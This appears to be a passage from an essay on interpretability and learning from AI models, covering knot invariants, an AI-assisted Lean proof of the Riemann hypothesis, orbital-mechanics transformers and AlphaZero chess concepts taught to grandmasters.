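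Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used sparse autoencoders to examine the main stream of activity that passes between the models' layers. Many of the features matched known biological processes, and switching off a feature usually affected the related genes more than others. But when Kendiukhov tested 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that regulate genes, only three had feature responses specific to their known target genes. Training the autoencoder on more tissues raised this to five. The models therefore seem to have learned a good deal about which genes work together but little about which regulate which.

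Posner and colleagues are right that interpreting a model doesn't show that its contents are true. But Lemos and colleagues found a true law by examining part of a network, and they could check it against three more years of orbits. Interpretability can therefore produce hypotheses about the world if the model has learned something true and researchers can test it independently.

### Transformers that learn ellipses or forces

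The transformer's failure may also be due more to how Vafa and colleagues trained it than to a limitation of transformers in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the released model and traced the problem to the bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the transformer has to learn which bins are next to each other. A linear probe that tried to read positions from the trained lists reached an R² of only 0.86. A model with such a distorted representation of space can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

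Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates directly and added noise during training so the models would learn to cope with their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

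The reason is that two positions are too few to fit the ellipse directly, but they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step, Newtonian mechanics gives:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The model already has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which it has to work out from the planet's position. With 100 positions it can fit the whole curve, which is less sensitive to noise and gave more accurate forecasts. Training for accuracy alone therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Ellipses are a real regularity, so someone who had never heard of them could still learn something from such a model.

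This experiment shows that a transformer can represent the force, but not that it can learn the whole law. Every simulated star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to know what to probe for. They also chose two positions because Newtonian mechanics needs only two, although they argue that the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is not specific to gravity.

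Making the model larger may not help much. In smaller tests on a single oscillating coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that more data improved the learned map of positions, but with diminishing returns. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each bin made little difference, while using fewer bins helped a great deal. Posner and colleagues, however, leave open the possibility that predictive models will learn explanatory mechanisms through scale alone.

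Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, and PySR did not recover Newton's law from the predictions. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

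In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the next-position training, and used a transformer of about the same size as the original. They added a second training task, predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the forecasts, even though the model did not use its angular momentum predictions to generate them. But across their experiments, more accurate predictions of physical quantities did not always lead to more reliable long-range forecasts.

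*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar gap in programs that learn to control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Some programs that learned from images scored well even though their internal forecasts of the motion soon became inaccurate. The researchers took one of these programs, removed the parts trained to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the forecasts alone. Its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

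## Mathematics: a new knot quantity and a very long machine proof

Mathematics is a good place to check whether people have learned something true from a trained model, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a formula holds in every case, while physicists can only test it against more data. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. The network's success led mathematicians on the team to define a new quantity and prove a theorem about it.

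### Two kinds of knot invariant

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two loops are the same knot if one can move into the shape of the other without breaking or passing through itself. A knot invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every version of a knot, however tangled it looks.

One invariant is the signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. Mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot and record in a table how loops on that surface wind around one another. They then find the table's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches space in different directions. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative eigenvalues. For the trefoil, the simplest true knot, the table has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its two eigenvalues, −1 and −3, are both negative, so the signature is −2.

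Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these hyperbolic knots has only one such geometry, so any length or volume within it is an invariant.

Three geometric invariants describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is flat in the way a rolled-up sheet of paper is, and cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other side, the meridian, goes once around the tube. The number a is how far the meridian leans along the longitude, and b is how far it extends at right angles to it. If a is zero, the parallelogram is a rectangle.

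### Prediction, then attribution

The team suspected that the algebraic and geometric invariants had an undiscovered connection. They calculated invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random ones. They trained a network with three layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It predicted the signature correctly for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with 25 per cent for a baseline. It was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even.

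This accuracy showed that a connection existed but not what it was. To find out, the team used attribution, a group of methods that estimate which inputs matter to a network's output. They put the inputs on a common scale and calculated how much the network's error would change if one input changed slightly while the others stayed the same. This sensitivity, averaged over all the knots, was highest for λ, a and b, and the ranking held up when the team retrained the network ten times.

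Attribution scores describe the network and can mislead people about the subject being studied. For example, if two inputs carry the same information, a network may rely on either one. The team therefore trained a second network on λ, a and b alone. It was about as accurate as the original, so the other inputs added almost nothing to the original's accuracy.

### The natural slope

A plot of the signature against a, with colours for different values of λ, showed a clear but non-linear pattern. According to DeepMind (2021), the attribution results guided Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, to a single quantity that combines all three numbers. The team named it the natural slope:

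slope = λa / (a² + b²)

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains what this means geometrically. A straight line on the tube that leaves the meridian at right angles runs along the knot and eventually returns to the meridian, having covered one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope. It is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and far from zero when the parallelogram is very slanted.

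The signature is roughly half the slope, as two of their examples show:

| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the correct signature for the stevedore knot. For the knot 12a52 it gives −10, which is off by 2.

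A linear model that used only the slope matched the full network's accuracy of 78 per cent. By this measure, the network has no advantage that an untranslated concept might explain. The match isn't conclusive, since the two models could be wrong about different knots. Davies and colleagues also did not report looking for the slope in the network's internal activity, so the network may have made its predictions without using it.

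### A conjecture that fitted the data but was false

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature has a limit that depends only on the knot's volume, meaning the hyperbolic volume of the space around it. For some constants c₁ and c₂,

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team found counterexamples by joining the ends of braids, which are woven strands, to make about 36,000 knots. They chose the braids specifically to break the conjecture.

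A result in Davies and colleagues' mathematical paper shows why the conjecture fails. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are twisted together, each full twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers twice the signature by only about 8, so 100 more twists widen the gap between the two by about 100. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true.

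Twisting also creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius captures this kind of tightness. It is the largest radius at which a ball centred anywhere outside the tube does not overlap itself. The theorem that the mathematicians finally proved includes it. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

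Nobody knows the best value of c, but the examples show it must be at least about 0.234, and 0.3 may be enough. To prove the theorem, the mathematicians constructed for each knot a surface of limited complexity whose edge closely follows the natural slope. An older theorem gives the signature from any surface bounded by the knot, as a main term plus a correction. The main term depends on how the surface's edge winds around the knot, and the correction can't exceed the surface's complexity.

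The first conjecture failed because it was based on randomly sampled knots, which are rarely heavily twisted. Even millions of examples gave little information about the heavily twisted ones. The mathematicians found the problem because they knew which knots to check.

The natural slope has other uses, which is good evidence that it is a concept and not just a summary of one dataset. Topologists often make new spaces by removing the tube around a knot and gluing it back in differently, and they label each of these operations with a fraction. A few of the operations produce a space with no hyperbolic geometry. For one well-known knot with a slope of −18.2, every such operation except the trivial one has a label between 16 and 20, close to the slope with its sign reversed, which the theorem helps explain. The slope also gives a limit on how simple a surface the knot can bound in four dimensions,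 apparently the first such limit to come from hyperbolic geometry. Other mathematicians had defined similar quantities, but none had connected them with the signature.

### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

People did most of the work in this discovery:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the signature and the geometric invariants | Mathematicians |
| Calculating the invariants for millions of knots | Conventional mathematical software |
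| Showing that geometry predicts the signature | Network |
| Picking out λ, a and b | Attribution, with a second network as a check |
| Combining them into the natural slope | Mathematicians |
| Finding the counterexamples | Mathematicians, with software |
| Stating and proving the theorem | Mathematicians |

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argues that the *Nature* paper overstates the network's role. The problem had only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, so Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the same connection. Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition", because the network only indicated which features seemed important, and the understanding came from the mathematicians. Davis adds that everyone involved had an incentive to emphasize the AI, since it was the reason for the publicity.

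The team does not seem to have published a direct reply. Their own results support part of the criticism, since a linear model does as well as the network once it has the slope. But somebody had to think of the slope first, and linear regression on the original inputs could not have expressed it, because no weighted sum of λ, a and b equals λa / (a² + b²). More flexible conventional methods might have worked, and symbolic regression probably would have, given how short the formula is, but Davis did not test any of them. Davies and colleagues found it surprising that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field, even though these other methods were available. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) argues more generally that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples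 might lie.

Davis is probably right that another method could have replaced the network, but the natural slope would still be new and the theorem would still be true. Attribution may have helped more than Davis allows. It ranked the injectivity radius just below the tube measurements, and it ranked short closed paths high too. The mathematicians used the injectivity radius to repair the conjecture and the short paths to prove a more precise version, although they don't state that the ranking gave them the idea.

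The team's other result, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, is a stronger example of attribution as a source of hypotheses. These polynomials are important in the study of symmetry. A 40-year-old conjecture held that each one depends only on the shape of a certain graph, but these graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs. Attribution then showed that one type of edge appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions, even though the network's inputs did not include edge types. This pattern, which the mathematicians had not expected, led them to find a way to split each graph into two simpler parts and to prove a formula for the polynomial.

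Davis accepted that ordinary statistics would not have been enough in this case, but warned that it might be a one-off. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that another group has since used the same approach to obtain a rigorous result about affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, which are objects in algebraic geometry.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematicians had the concept of the natural slope before they had a proof, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before the concept. The hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the vertical line with real part ½. If they do, the number of primes up to x stays very close to a known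 estimate, with an error that grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. There was no readable paper. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke and put it at about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

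The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians mean, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the logic. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks with the same result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

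None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether the step contains a major idea or routine algebra. Rubinstein's check covered 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other items that the results depend on. People can read any one of them, because they are all written in a language that people designed, but the list doesn't show which few are central to the argument. The proof is more like the merchant's list of a million prices than an alien concept, because it can be stated but is too long to use.

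That may change quickly. The short version appeared five days after the original and has less than half a per cent of its lines, so a first explanation can be far longer than it needs to be. But a shorter version isn't always clearer. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for reading, which is about four times as long as the short one.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof so far

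*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, already gives mathematicians a three-stage outline of the argument. The first stage sets an upper limit on how far a weighted count of the primes up to x can rise above its expected value. The limit is only slightly larger than the square root of x, and it holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. These stretches occur arbitrarily far along the number line. The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the count over the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there can't be one. The third rules out zeros on the left, because a known symmetry pairs each of them with a zero on the right.

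The last two stages use well-understood methods, and the hard part is proving the limit. The approach derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler version of the hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses a function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

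Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, so about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length. The chain is probably the best candidate so far for a new idea from the proof that people could use elsewhere, though a description like this is still far from a working understanding of it.

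Rubinstein has tried to write a readable account of the proof with the help of three AI systems, but much is still missing. The guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates. It proves the estimates, but reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof establishes the final theorem regardless, so these gaps affect only the human explanation.

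In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow was readable, and one about the related Navier–Stokes equations had a broadly clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last. From a first look, Tao thought it drew on the full power of two large areas of modern number theory, and he expected it to take some time to digest. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise left explaining the proof's new ideas to future work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*).

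These judgements were all made within days of the release, and people are working hard on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. Other AI proofs have already become understandable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis.

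Mathematicians care about this because they often value a famous problem mainly for the ideas its solution produces. In September, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) pointed out that an answer would barely affect weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on digesting proofs, which includes finding for each result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

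AI systems can help with that work, but people need to check the systems' explanations separately. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for which the company had released a written proof and a Lean proof. The study found that the two did not correspond, so the successful Lean check did not show that the written argument was correct. Someone who learned the ideas from the written proof could have learned an argument that nobody had verified.

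## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers took patterns that nobody could name from the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero. They then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn these patterns from examples.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result of the game. The search explores sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and selects a move. DeepMind trained the program only on games against itself, using no human games.

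### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that people already had. They trained linear probes on each layer of the network at many stages during training. The labels came from 116 functions they wrote, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops, and from the hand-written evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine.

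The probes could detect many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. For most of these concepts, they did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. The probes did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, and they scored zero on random labels, so their success reflected something the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone. The resulting piece values converged on roughly those beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

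AlphaZero had therefore learned part of human chess knowledge without a human teacher, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But separate training runs sometimes produced different results. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave one of Black's replies a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Human experts consider the two moves equally good.

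The probes' accuracy also stopped improving about halfway through the network, and for some concepts it fell. McGrath and colleagues suggested that the later layers either choose the move or compute something outside the researchers' list of concepts. When they broke down the activations without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in those layers.

### From a choice of moves to a direction

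Schut and colleagues, including several members of the 2022 team, searched these later layers for new concepts. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. A disagreement may point to something AlphaZero learned late in training.

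For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that a direction in the network's activations represents it. They looked for the direction v that solves this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of d activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a worse line. The product v · z gives the reading along v, as in the metal sheets example. The condition requires the preferred line to have the higher reading throughout. Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most of them to zero, like the L1 penalty in the dark matter study.

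Suppose a layer had three neurons with these invented activations:

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 1, −3 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 2.5 | 5, 2.5, 2 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 9, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 2 | 4, 0, −1 |

Only the first neuron is higher in the preferred line at every step. If the readings must differ by at least 1, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which ignores the other two neurons. Without a minimum difference, a v of all zeros would satisfy every condition.

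AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these cases, the team reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

A direction found this way can easily be meaningless. Layer 19, one of the two layers the team concentrated on, has 16,384 neurons. If each comparison were a coin toss, about 16 of them would come out higher in the preferred line ten times in a row. The team added comparisons with worse lines that branch off one or more moves later, so fewer directions would fit by chance. But many of the directions still described familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the team needed ways to discard them.

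### What the rank comparison shows

The team chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They fed positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations in two tables, with one row per position. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce its rows.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
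|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's representations of its own games span 412 more independent directions than its representations of human games, or about 5 per cent more. At layer 23, which helps choose the move, the difference is about 3 per cent. The raw inputs for the two sets of games have almost the same rank (number of independent directions), so a greater variety of piece placements does not obviously explain the gap. Schut and colleagues use rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and treat the difference as evidence that M−H, the set of concepts AlphaZero has and humans lack, is not empty.

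Rank is a weak stand-in for the number of ideas. The two neurons in the metal sheets example have a rank of 2 whether the merchant has two ideas about sheets or fifty. An unusual arrangement of pieces can add a direction without any new idea behind it, and a faint variation adds as much to the rank as a strong one. A higher rank also doesn't show that AlphaZero's games include everything found in human games and more, because one space can have more dimensions than another without containing it.

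Both tables also come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison describes how the program represents human games, which could be quite different from what grandmasters know. A player may understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Filtering by teachability and novelty

The team discarded directions that a weaker network could not learn from. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line has the higher reading at every step. As the student, they used the latest version from AlphaZero's training whose top move matched the final version's on less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This version could play chess but apparently had not yet learned the concept.

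The team trained the student on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the final AlphaZero. They then measured how often the two chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so Schut and colleagues trained a control group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than the ones trained on prototypes. In the examples they show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

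But students trained on prototypes also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been good training material in general, regardless of any concept they shared. A similar doubt applies to the grandmasters' lessons.

The second filter tests novelty. The team extracted a set of basic directions from the human games and another from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the same number of basic directions in each set:

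novelty score = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

For example, suppose a concept's direction is (3, 4). If the main direction in human games lies along the first neuron, it reproduces the concept's first component but not its second, so the squared error is 4² = 16. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games lies along the second neuron, it reproduces only the second component, so the squared error is 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7.

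The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games described it better for every number of basic directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 original concepts, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter is easier to pass than its name suggests. The directions came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, so we would expect those games to describe them better than the human games do, even if the underlying ideas were old. Any positive score was enough to pass. Even a high score shows only that a pattern is unusual in the human games, not that it is unknown to people.

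### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The team then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters who all hold or have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results don't show who got which score.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that the others did not see. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and describing their thinking. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They were not told which puzzles shared a concept and were given no verbal descriptions of the concepts.

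| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The PNAS version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's figure. The one-puzzle discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result.

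After the lessons, scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The fourth grandmaster gained only one correct answer across four concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, some puzzles may have been harder than others, or a player may have overthought the answer. Four puzzles per concept are too few to distinguish these explanations.

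### A bishop that moves twice

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings a bishop out to e3 and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead. If Black then attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

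That pawn matters because of a queen sacrifice a few moves later. AlphaZero's line continues:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6 |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles |
| 11 | Knight captures on d4 | Pawn takes the knight |
| 12 | Queen takes the pawn | Knight to g4 |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes the bishop | |

Black's knight move to g4 exposes White's queen to a bishop. White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, and takes the knight and then the bishop, worth 6 together. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and AlphaZero evaluates White's position as better. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

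A chess player can follow all of this, since provoking a weakness and giving up material for a long-term advantage are both well-known ideas. The researchers were surprised to see the two used together here, with the bishop's detour preparing a sacrifice that might come four moves later.

The concept behind the puzzle is harder to identify. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with White moving the queen to d2. In one line, this prepares White to sacrifice a pawn on b4, close to White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance "is not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages and prevent the opponent's plans. They admit it is unclear exactly what the two positions have in common.

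They also compared the direction with those for human concepts and found links to "space", the territory a player controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links suggest which familiar ideas are involved but don't define the concept. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so the lesson may have worked without a definition. Cappelen and Dever imagine people learning an alien category from examples in much the same way.

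### How strong is the evidence of learning?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance, looks too small. Each concept's score can change only by a whole number of puzzles, so with eight rises, two falls and three ties, the smallest standard error consistent with the reported average is about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, instead of seven times.

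The improvement is probably more than luck, but it may not have come from learning the concepts. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions or simply solved two sets of puzzles. After seeing a dozen examples in which the natural move was wrong, a player might start to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for non-obvious ideas and so are harder to influence this way, which is plausible but untested.

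A better experiment would teach some grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, the control the team had already used with the networks. A stricter control would use positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, without sorting them by concept. If lessons from those positions worked equally well, the extracted directions would have added nothing.

The final phase also used different puzzles from the first, because the players had seen the solutions to the originals. The team divided the puzzles between the phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier, but with so few puzzles the sets could easily have differed in difficulty by chance. Having half the players start with each set would have reduced this problem.

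An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good guide, but some positions have more than one good move. For instance, different training runs preferred different replies in the Ruy Lopez, although those preferences came from the network without its search. A grandmaster could therefore have found an equally good move and received no credit, or learned to imitate AlphaZero's choices without playing any better. The team published the puzzles, so other researchers could check them with a different engine, but the players' individual answers are private and AlphaZero is proprietary.

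At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well, because he co-authored the 2022 study and analysed games between versions of the program for it. His familiarity makes the group less typical even of elite players, though it would not by itself explain an improvement between the phases.

Kim and colleagues later proposed a more direct test of whether someone has learned a chess concept. A model would give examples and quizzes on "superhuman chess concept 23", and the learner would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions. The grandmasters only had to find a move, which they might have found by calculation or for reasons unrelated to the concept.

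### New concepts or familiar ones used differently

Schut and colleagues say the concepts they discovered in AlphaZero often combine known ideas in ways that depart from human principles. They do not claim that AlphaZero has ideas foreign to chess players. They speculate that people have stronger prior beliefs about which ideas matter in a given position. AlphaZero, for example, puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

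One of their examples illustrates the second habit. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the king on one side of the board, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only one that keeps White's advantage. Players can understand the plan in familiar chess terms if they are willing to consider it.

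Schut and colleagues also suggest that the difference may come partly from different goals. AlphaZero learned to find the best move, while people play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. People may therefore understand a move they rarely play but have good reasons to avoid it.

A new combination of old ideas can still be a new concept, as the natural slope of a knot was. But the slope has a formula and a theorem about it, while the chess concepts have no formula or agreed description. For now, the evidence that AlphaZero discovered new ideas is at least as well explained by it weighing familiar ones differently. Either would count as superhuman knowledge under Schut and colleagues' definition.

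People can also learn from strong programs without looking inside them. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which Marc Lanctot cites in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs introduced unconventional moves. Chess players had likewise been studying AlphaZero's published games for years, and a 2019 book, *Game Changer*, describes many of the plans it often used. The grandmasters in the experiment also learned from moves, since they never saw the directions or activations inside the network. Interpretability's contribution was to choose and group the positions, and nobody has yet measured how much that helped.

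### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

If AlphaZero's later layers contain new concepts, we might expect human ones to become less prominent there. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found this pattern in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). They adapted one of their methods from the AlphaZero study.

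In layers 2 to 5 of the transformer's 18 layers, the best method usually identified the concepts with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had generally fallen to 50 to 65 per cent, and guessing would achieve about 50. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used a fact about the centre to choose one, it may no longer need to keep that fact in readable form. Even when a concept can no longer be read from the network, that doesn't show that an unfamiliar one has replaced it. The pattern also may not hold for AlphaZero, because the preprint by Schut and colleagues reports that directions for concepts from a human test suite still worked about 92 per cent of the time at layer 19.

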